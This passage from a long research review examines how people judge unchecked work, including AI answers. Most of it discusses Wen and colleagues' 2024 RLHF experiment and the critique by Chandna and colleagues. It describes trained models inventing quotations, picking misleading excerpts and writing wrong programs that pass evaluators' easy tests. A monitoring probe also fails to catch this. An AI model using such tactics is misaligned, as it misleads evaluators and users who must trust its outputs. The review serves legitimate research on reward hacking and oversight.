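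Investors might favour enthusiastic founders because they expect them to succeed, or because they like them and would enjoy working with them. To separate these explanations, Hu and Ma had 102 business students at Yale watch ten pitches each. The students said whether they would invest and estimated the chance that the company would still be in business in three years if funded. They earned bonus points for picking companies that had done well and for accurate estimates.

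For each standard deviation of enthusiasm, the students were 12.5 percentage points more likely to invest, and they put the chance of survival 2 points higher. In reality, among the companies that had received funding, survival was 11.7 points lower. Hu and Ma add these two figures to get an error of 13.7 points in the students' beliefs. They multiply it by 2.208, the estimated effect of beliefs on investment, which gives 0.302. When they hold beliefs constant, enthusiasm still raises investment by 0.067, which they attribute to taste. The share of the bias due to mistaken beliefs is then

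0.302 / (0.302 + 0.067) = 82%,

which leaves 18% for taste.

This calculation compares the students with an ideal judge, who would have lowered the chance of survival by 11.7 points for each standard deviation of enthusiasm, so it does not explain why the students invested as they did. The students' beliefs rose by only 2 points, which accounts for about 4.4 points of extra investment (0.020 × 2.208 ≈ 0.044), compared with 6.7 points for taste. These add up to 11.1 points, close to the 12.5 that Hu and Ma observed, whereas the two numbers in Hu and Ma's formula add up to almost 37. By this estimate, taste influenced the students somewhat more than beliefs did.

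Mistaken beliefs are the main problem only if the ideal judge's figure of 11.7 points is right. That figure comes from funded companies, so selection may have produced it. The estimate for taste is also uncertain. If students reported their beliefs carelessly, some of the effect of those beliefs would look like taste. Real investors may also care more about liking a founder than Hu and Ma's students did, since the students knew they would never have to meet one.

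### The same ideas before and after someone tried them

Selection would be much less of a problem if people carried out every project, whether or not it looked promising. Si, Hashimoto and Yang came close to this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a research idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

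In an earlier study, reviewers who saw only the proposals rated the language model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. After researchers carried out both sets of ideas, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored slightly higher on many measures.

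Polished prose is unlikely to explain that early lead, because all the proposals followed the same template and Si and his colleagues used a language model to rewrite them in a common style before review. The reviewers were probably responding mainly to the proposals' content. A plan can sound original and exciting in any style, and its weakness may appear only when someone runs the experiment.

This is one of the few studies in which people judged the same work before and after it was finished. It is small, and the later scores were still reviewers' opinions of short papers, which are only a rough guide to eventual value. But a judge who saw these proposals without any polish would still have overrated the language model's ideas.

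### When language models supply the polish

If language models let anyone write well, good writing may stop being a sign of strong work, as it did for the editor in the earlier example, whose unsound drafts became as polished as the sound ones. Two studies from 2025 suggest this has begun to happen.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in Science, Kusumegi and colleagues analysed about two million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. They used a detector to estimate which authors had written with the help of a language model. More complex language went with a higher chance of later publication in a journal or at a conference among papers with no sign of such help, but with a lower chance among papers that showed signs of it.

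Complex language is usually harder to read, so this cue is almost the opposite of the clarity that Feld's editors added, but the two findings are compatible. Before language models, authors who wrote complex prose may have been more expert or had more complicated results to report, but each of their papers might still have fared better after a good edit. An experiment on edited papers can isolate the effect of the prose because the research stays the same, whereas a comparison of different authors can test whether their prose is a clue to their research.

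The detector makes mistakes, and authors who use a language model may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their chances of publication. Referees and editors also decide what is published, and the prose may influence them. Even so, a referee who learned before 2022 to associate sophisticated language with good science may now be misled by it. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that language models lowered barriers for scientists who are not native speakers of English. Most of the New Zealand students were not native speakers either.

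In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert measured how closely cover letters were tailored to the job on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Before language models became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for a worker who had sent a tailored letter, as the theory of costly signalling would predict, but afterwards they were not. This is consistent with employers noticing that tailoring no longer meant much, though other things on the website may have changed over the same period.

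Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market to simulate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about workers' ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes a complete loss of information, so the actual effect may be smaller. Employers can also look at reviews from a freelancer's earlier jobs, but these wouldn't help them spot a talented newcomer who has none.

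## Experiments in which people judge answers written by language models

Experimenters can have a language model answer the same question confidently or hesitantly, briefly or at length, and show each version to different readers. An employer reading a tailored cover letter can't make this kind of comparison, because they don't see the letter the applicant would have written unaided. The readers in the experiments judged finished answers that they had little time or knowledge to check, so the results concern unchecked work rather than partial work. The models in the main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and made many more mistakes than the best models do now.

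### Assertive and hesitant answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models from that year summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do things such as make sloe gin. They added a hidden instruction to write either cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic, or authoritatively, as if it knew the topic very well. They also used other instructions to request simple or complex language.

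Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, gave 7,200 annotations on 1,500 outputs. One group rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The instructions might have changed how many errors the outputs really contained, so the three authors checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. These are the shares of outputs with a factual error, leaving out cases where the model refused to answer:

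| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive outputs and the most in cautious ones, but the authors found more errors in the assertive outputs than in the cautious ones. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught at most about a tenth of the errors in assertive text and just over half of those in cautious text.

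The procedure probably made the crowdworkers look worse than they were. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking a pair of outputs for seven kinds of error. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues combined four people's verdicts by majority vote, which discards most errors that only one person notices.

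The authors' own figures are also uncertain. Their 300 examples included only about 60 for each instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to 6 and 14 outputs with errors, a difference that chance could produce. The authors also knew which result they expected. It is safest to conclude that crowdworkers judged assertive text to be more accurate without evidence that it was. If cautious outputs did contain fewer errors, one reason may be that they were shorter and made fewer claims.

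The authors also found fewer factual errors in complex outputs than in simple ones, again by only a few outputs. If that difference is real, complex language was a somewhat valid cue of accuracy that the crowdworkers failed to use, since they reported errors about equally often in both kinds of output.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. This doesn't establish that people rewarded the tone, because good answers may also sound more assertive. Raters also scored how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a persuasive answer is close to what many people would call a good one. When a hidden instruction changed the tone, assertive outputs got only slightly higher quality ratings than ordinary ones, and cautious outputs got the lowest.

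A general impression of quality can also affect judgments of fact. In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output next to a prompt it had not been written for. The crowdworkers then reported more factual errors, although the output's claims were no less accurate. They may have decided that the response was bad and then expected to find mistakes.

### Tone in step-by-step explanations

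In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated tone by changing only certain words, whereas a hidden instruction changes the whole answer. One version used "might" and "perhaps", for example, and another used "definitely" and "it is evident that". GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written the texts, which explained why the behaviour in a picture and its caption was morally acceptable or not. Park's team planted an error in some explanations and left the rest sound. Each of 800 online workers judged one explanation. This experiment comes closest to judging the steps of a longer task, although the workers also saw the final verdict.

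Workers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations. Missing steps, which leave nothing on the page to object to, were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the ordinary output of six models.

A confident tone cut the odds that a worker would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. A worker with a 60% chance of reporting an error in the neutral version would have a 48% chance in the confident one. But tone had no detectable effect on whether workers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. In the photograph experiments, a confident adviser was more persuasive when there was no feedback. Perhaps tone sways readers less on questions of right and wrong, where they already have opinions,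 than when they are guessing a stranger's weight.

The 39% comes from a single estimate covering both sound and flawed explanations. Confident wording may therefore make people reluctant to object to anything, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The workers also had to say whether there was an error before they answered anything else. Readers who aren't asked to look for errors would probably notice fewer.

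### Long explanations and articulate ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. The 301 participants, most without specialist knowledge, each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

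Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities the models computed for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but participants never saw those probabilities, and the explanations conveyed little of the information in them.

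In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations that the researchers varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the briefest had only a statement like "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the sure and unsure wordings without regard to whether the answer was right, which would mislead anyone who relied on them.

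Length could hardly have been a good cue for the multiple-choice questions. The researchers first obtained the model's answer and then prompted it to explain that answer, so it would produce a paragraph in favour of B whether or not B was right. Most participants lacked the knowledge, of physics for example, to look for a flaw in such a paragraph, so the extra words mainly showed them that an explanation existed.

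Judges with some training also miss errors. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, 20 minutes to assess answers to real programming questions. For each question they saw one answer from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and one human answer marked as accepted on the website Stack Overflow. They could search the web and run the code, and all of them tested at least one answer that way. They still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

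The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 35% of cases, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Choosing at random would have given about 63%, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. Overall, the programmers rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

When Kabir and colleagues asked the programmers why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 mentioned thorough, readable solutions or explanations that seemed logical and insightful, and six mentioned a lack of expertise. These reasons are plausible, but people don't always know what influenced them, and the researchers didn't vary the style of the answers to find out. They found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, though with 12 people they could easily have overlooked one. In a wider check of 517 ChatGPT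 answers, they found mistakes in 52% and unnecessary material in 77%, but those answers came from a 2023 model that was far weaker at programming than current ones.

### Answers that admit doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedged wording helps readers find errors. In its preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated these answers in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

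| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9, both statistically significant effects. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate.

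The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so these results do not establish that first-person hedges work better. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. The corresponding difference in the first-person group was smaller and not significant.

People were less willing to use the system after first-person hedges than after impersonal ones, and they more often attributed the doubt to the system's limitations (21% compared with 7%). Gaertig and Simmons found something similar with human advisers, who lost credibility by saying they were unsure but not by giving a probability. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they are the wording with the best-supported benefit.

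Hedges on some answers may also have prompted people to check the others more carefully. In the first-person group, accuracy was 74% on unhedged answers and 76% on hedged ones, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges. The comparison between groups is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, whereas a useful system would hedge when it is likely to be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty. To estimate what better hedging could achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the probability the model had computed. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

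However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They had no better source than the model, and when they departed from its answer they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim's participants could search the web, so a hedge gave them a reason to check the answer there. Whether admitting doubt improves decisions may depend largely on whether the reader has another source to consult.

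Showing doubt in more detail can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking how uncertain individual words were made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect its errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they took the markings as proof that the answer had already been checked. Showing uncertainty about the answer as a whole did lower people's confidence in their own final answers.

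Links to sources may have a similar effect, even on readers who never open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarizes other controlled studies, reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer only weakly. Kim's participants opened a link for only about a third of the AI answers, though they said they had used the links for about two thirds. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

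### When the model is seldom wrong

Kim's participants did better without the AI partly because half of its answers were wrong. When it was right, 88.5% of the people who saw its unhedged answers got the question right, compared with 77.9% of those without AI. When it was wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. Suppose a newer system is right on a share *a* of questions, and people respond to its answers as they did in the experiment:

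accuracy with AI = 0.885 × a + 0.330 × (1 − a)

accuracy without AI = 0.779 × a + 0.647 × (1 − a)

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.75. If the system is right 95% of the time, people with it would score about 86% and people without it about 77%. This estimate is rough, because the questions a better system gets wrong may also be harder for people. But it suggests that readers can do well by trusting a very accurate model even if they can't spot its mistakes.

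In this calculation, people still accept about two thirds of the wrong answers, however rare those answers are. That matters most when a single mistake can do serious harm, as in medicine, or when developers use these judgments to train a model. The calculation assumes that readers stay equally careful as errors become rarer, but they may grow less careful. It also assumes that a newer model's wrong answers are no more convincing than Copilot's were in 2023, but training on human approval might make them more convincing.

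## The 2024 experiment on training with human feedback, and the dispute over it

Training on human approval might make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making them rarer. Wen and colleagues tested this in an experiment released in 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. People accepted more of the models' wrong answers after the training, although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reran part of the training and reported serious faults in it. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared in the blog-post track of ICLR 2026. It concerns how the models came to mislead people, not whether people were misled.

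In most earlier experiments on reward hacking, models had exploited crude automatic scores, and people could easily see that the output was bad. One summarization model, for example, earned high scores with barely readable text. In other experiments, researchers had deliberately induced misleading behaviour, for instance by instructing a model to deceive. Wen and colleagues called such induced behaviour I-Sophistry, with I for intended. They named their own result U-Sophistry because they believed it arose unintentionally from a standard RLHF pipeline. The dispute is about this claim, which is also what made the experiment important.

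### Three rewards and two tasks

The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of reading questions. A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,800 words. The wrong option was always the one that had attracted the most votes from earlier readers. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic puzzle from a dataset called APPS. In both tasks, the evaluators judged finished but unchecked work.

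Wen and colleagues measured each output in three ways:

| | Reading questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | The answer matches the one chosen by several readers without a time limit | The program passes every test for the problem, 34 on average |
| Human reward | An evaluator with 3 minutes accepts the answer | An evaluator with 10 minutes accepts the program |
| Training reward | A reward model gives the answer and argument a high score | The program passes the two easiest tests |

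The researchers tried two reward models for the reading questions. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 examples in which people had judged answers and arguments of this kind. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically tried each program on two or three simple inputs. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, defined as those passed by the most programs from the starting model. It imitated hurried evaluators fairly well, including their mistakes. Its verdicts correlated 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another, whereas whether a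 program passed every test correlated only 0.49 with the evaluators' verdicts.

The experiment used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's best models. Each was first trained to imitate existing examples (531 answers with arguments for the reading model, 2,148 correct programs for the programming model) and then to maximize one of the rewards.

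Wen's team hired 45 freelancers for the reading task, including teachers, writers and editors, and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, removing those who cheated or tested the programs carelessly. These evaluators were probably harder to fool than the anonymous visitors who rate models online. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and none judged the same question twice.

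### What training did to the evaluators' verdicts

Each comparison used 250 questions. Evaluators could accept or reject an output with 100% or 75% confidence, or say they were unsure, which counted as rejection. These are the results before and after training:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
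| Error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, so the models' work had not earned the extra approval. (Both reading columns begin with the same model. Their starting figures differ presumably because the choice of questions depended partly on which ones the trained model got wrong.)

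The evaluators did not do well on the reading questions even before the model was trained with human feedback. About half the answers were right, and tossing a coin would have given an error rate of 50%. In three minutes, at 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read only about a fifth of an average passage, and less after reading the argument.

The 58.5% error rate in the first column is odd. If half the answers are right, an evaluator who cannot tell right from wrong will be mistaken half the time, however persuasive the arguments are. The higher rate means the evaluators must have accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. A model that argued equally well for every answer would not have this effect. Chance may partly explain the result, and so may the choice of wrong options, since each was the one that the most earlier readers had found tempting.

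The false positive rates are not very precise because each comparison uses only about 100 questions, those that the model got wrong both before and after training. If each question had received one independent verdict, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 points either way. The increase for programs could then be anywhere from about 5 to 32 points.

Wen's team also checked whether a few easily misled evaluators accounted for the result. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and for 76% with the general one. Among the ten students who judged programs, it rose for nine. If each student had been equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time.

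The evaluators also put at least as much effort into judging the model's work after it was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs.

The evaluators' stated confidence is less informative. After the model was trained, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence on reading questions, and more wrong programs with 75% confidence. But the pay for judging programs encouraged them to overstate their confidence. They earned $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one at 100% confidence, compared with $4 and $2 at 75%. An evaluator with a 55% chance of being right could expect $5.40 for claiming certainty and only $3.10 for claiming 75%. Wen's team warn readers not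 to treat the stated confidence levels as true probabilities. The approval and error rates don't have this problem, because a right verdict always paid more than a wrong one.

### The control trained on true correctness

If flaws in the training reward caused the models to mislead people, models trained on the true reward should mislead them less. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained models this way and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

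This supports their explanation, but the reading control changed two things: it rewarded the right answer and stopped rewarding the argument. Nothing in training pushed the model to improve its explanations, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. The control therefore can't show whether arguments become misleading when a well-informed judge rewards them. The comparison is cleaner for programs, which have no separate argument to reward. Evaluators there became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

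### Invented quotations and consistent arguments

To find out why wrong answers had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues read the models' arguments alongside the evaluators' comments. Both the starting model and the trained one invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Asked in one example what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals, the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. It supported this with a supposed quotation from the passage, full of named researchers and sums in the billions. The evaluator accepted the answer, citing the statistics as a reason.

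The trained model also picked real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. One question asked whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story were robots or an alien race. They were robots, but the model quoted lines that made them sound like aliens, and an evaluator was satisfied. A reader who checks such a quotation will find it in the story, so checking may increase her trust.

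Consistency also helped wrong answers persuade evaluators. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed at once. The trained model kept to one answer, and its logical errors were harder to see. Fluency may have contributed to these results, since an argument that doesn't contradict itself is easier to follow. Precise figures also make an answer look well researched. But nobody varied these features separately, and the explanation relies on selected examples and evaluators' accounts of their own reasons. This evidence shows how some wrong answers succeeded but doesn't establish how much each feature mattered.

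### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Passing these tests did not mean that a program was closer to being right. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the starting model's version failed at least one of the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

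The model had never seen the evaluators' tests. It had trained on the two easiest tests for other problems, and the methods that passed those evidently also worked on the simple inputs that evaluators tend to choose. Passing a few tests is normally good evidence that a program works. If 35% of programs are right, all of these pass a quick test, and 29.6% of the wrong ones pass too, then a program that passes has a 65% chance of being right. If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass to 47.9%, the chance falls to 53%.

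The programs also became harder to read. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong programs had more branching paths and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces into which programmers divide a task. Fluency does not explain why approval rose by 14 points, because evaluators who judged programs by how easy they were to follow should have approved these less often. The difficulty may even have helped the wrong programs, because evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests instead.

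As a shortcut for finding faults, evaluators also looked for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads an item before the start of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines, so evaluators who searched this way found fewer faults, even when the program was wrong in some other way.

Wen's team then tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write bad code when a trigger appeared, and a probe of this type had spotted that code almost perfectly. On Wen's trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. Wen's team concluded that methods which catch deliberately induced deception may miss unintended deception. Another possibility is that the model had no internal sign that its output was wrong, since a small model can learn to write programs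 that pass easy tests without representing the difference between passing those tests and being right.

### The critique of the reading experiment

Chandna and his colleagues had planned to build on the experiment by using feedback from an AI system instead of people. They began by rerunning the training for reading questions with the general reward model, and again the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, with some choosing A and others B. Wen's team had not known that even the starting model it published chose B for 88.5% of questions. If A and B are right equally often, a model that always gives the same letter will be right half the time, however poorly it handles the questions.

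Chandna and colleagues then looked through the training code and found two faults:

- **The model being trained saw only the start of each passage.** The code cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Llama 2 could not have taken in the longest stories whole, but its limit was 4,096 tokens.
- **The reward models never saw the passage at all.** They received the question, the two possible answers and the model's response.

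Chandna's team tested how much the cuts mattered by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, both the full and the shortened passages. GPT-4o rated the shortened passage insufficient to determine the answer for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, which were held back for checking. These figures are a model's estimates, but they are probably roughly correct, because GPT-4o answered correctly more than 90% of the time with the full passage.

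A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would be right on 13.6% + 86.4%/2, or about 57%, of the validation questions. It might do a little better by using hints in the text. With such short passages, accuracy could hardly have risen far above chance whatever the reward, so the arguments were the main thing training could improve.

The second fault removed the penalty for inventing evidence. A reward model that has never received the story can't detect that a quotation is false. It can learn only which arguments sound like the ones people accepted, so it will score an invented quotation and a real one alike if they read equally well. Chandna's team call both faults major bugs by the standards of commercial RLHF, and complain that Wen's team did not mention them in the paper. An appendix does omit the story from its list of the task-specific reward model's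 inputs. But it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the lists were abbreviated.

Correctness on the reading questions rose in Wen's control run, which trained on the true reward, and this complicates the first point. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could still have learned something about the right answers, perhaps from the minority of answerable questions or from how right answers tend to be worded. Shortening the passages would then have limited improvement but not prevented it.

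### The corrected run

Chandna's team removed the faults and trained a new model. Both the model and the reward model received the full story. To make room for it, the researchers switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much more text. They also changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. A training curve in their appendix shows an even larger rise, from 36% to 70%. In the experiment by Wen's team, accuracy had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%.

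This shows that training on a general reward model can make answers to these questions much more accurate. It doesn't show by itself that the two faults caused the original result, because the newer model and the new instructions might also have helped. Chandna and colleagues therefore did another run in which they restored the cuts and again hid the story from the reward model, but kept the other changes.

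| Run | Story | Model and instructions | Accuracy after training | Reward hacking, as the critics define it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | Cut | Original | Slightly lower | Yes |
| Corrected | Full | New | 72% | No |
| Cuts restored | Cut | New | Near chance | No |

The last row counts against the critique. If missing text were enough to cause reward hacking, cutting the text should have brought it back, and it did not. Yet in their summary, Chandna's team attribute the reward hacking entirely to the two faults. Their runs support the weaker conclusion that access to the story made the large gain in accuracy possible. Something about the newer model or the instructions was enough to remove the reward hacking, but the team could not afford the further runs that might have shown which. They reply that either explanation would make the original finding fragile, since it would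 depend on one old model or on details of the instructions.

One candidate is the new instruction telling the reward model not to trust any quotation unless a check had marked it as a word-for-word match with the story. Invented quotations had been one of the original model's main ways of convincing people, and such a check would discourage them even if the reward model had no access to the story.

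The result also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna's team define it as training reward rising while accuracy falls. In the run with the cuts restored, accuracy stayed near chance, and their description of the graphs suggests that the reward rose. That already counts as reward hacking in the usual sense, and it is what one would expect if a model were learning to argue better without learning to answer better. The original differs from this run in that accuracy fell, but only by about two points in Wen's figures.

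Nobody outside the research team judged the new models' answers, so the runs cannot show whether people would have found them misleading. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, which is reasonable. But even a model that becomes much more accurate could make its remaining mistakes more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, while the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Evaluators would accept wrong answers on 20% of all questions, down from 24% before training, even though they would be less likely to catch each wrong answer.

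The corrected run also covers only one of the three comparisons. Chandna's team did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason it would avoid the same problems, since it was trained to score arguments without access to the story. Each of their runs took about three days on eight large processors.

### The reply from the original team

Chandna and his colleagues also posted a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong (2025), with a reply from the original team. The team describe their experiment as a model organism, AI researchers' term for a system built with a particular fault so that they can study it. They say that they designed the reward models to be flawed, but did not instruct the models to deceive people, train them on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They also say that intention is a matter of degree, and that training should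 not count as intentionally misleading merely because its reward can be exploited.

The researchers defend cutting long inputs short as common practice in popular training software. They say the leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, but many other companies cannot. They hid the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long document for every answer.

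The second defence has some force, because raters often do see less than they need. But a reward model that sees no passage is an extreme case, since even the experiment's own evaluators had the passage for three minutes. Wen told the critics that human judges in earlier research had also lacked the full story, but those judges had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine, or a second model arguing the opposite side.

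Raters' lack of time is no reason to show the model being trained only a tenth of the passage. A company that wanted a model to answer questions about long documents would have to show it the whole documents. Some companies may well shorten them by accident or to save money, and it is useful to know that this can produce persuasive nonsense. But a reader of the original paper would have taken "standard" to mean that the model had a fair chance of finding the answer.

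### The programming result

The critique is much weaker for programs. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code had cut off part of the problem description in 30% to 35% of cases (they give both figures). It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit might encourage dense code, since a program that exceeds it fails its tests. A model given only part of a problem might also add branches to cover conditions missing from the description. Either effect could help explain why the programs became harder to read.

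Neither obviously explains why wrong programs would pass the evaluators' tests, while the training reward explains it very directly. Chandna's team did not retrain the programming model. In the LessWrong version, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts accounted for most of the effect on programs.

Another objection to this part of the experiment is that the reward was weak by design, since a developer who has 34 tests for a problem has no reason to reward a program for passing only the two easiest. Wen's team chose this reward because it agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other, and for many programming tasks the only check is a person who tries a few inputs. The result is good evidence about what happens when training rewards passing a shallow check and people then apply a similar one, but it is weaker evidence about training with a thorough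 check.

### Which conclusions still hold

The faults in the training do not undermine the findings about the evaluators. The forty-five evaluators, who were screened and paid, judged outputs without knowing which model had written them. They accepted more wrong outputs after the model's training, while working about as hard. Their errors would be just as real if the misleading answers had come from a bug, a careless company or a deliberate attempt to deceive.

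The evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such errors is much weaker. For the reading questions, the training made it very hard for the model to become more accurate and gave the reward model no way to recognise invented evidence. These conditions favour persuasion over accuracy, although the run with the cuts restored leaves their exact role unclear. The extra 23 to 24 points of false positives on the reading questions should therefore not be used to estimate the effect in commercial systems. The programming result supports a narrower causal claim, that training a model on easy tests can lead it to write wrong programs that pass people's easy tests.

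Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the 2024 experiment is very informative about ordinary RLHF, in which developers pay annotators to judge outputs, because annotators can receive instructions, time and a reference document, whereas users press a button after a conversation.

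### Later experiments in which the model knew the facts

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human part of the experiment with the training corrected. The closest later work is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained shopping assistants based on Llama 2 and Llama 3. It removes one of the disputed features, because the model being trained can see the information it needs. A customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution and can choose among three products. The assistant sees a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. Another language model played the customer and compared assistants right after the conversations, before learning whether a purchase met the requirement.

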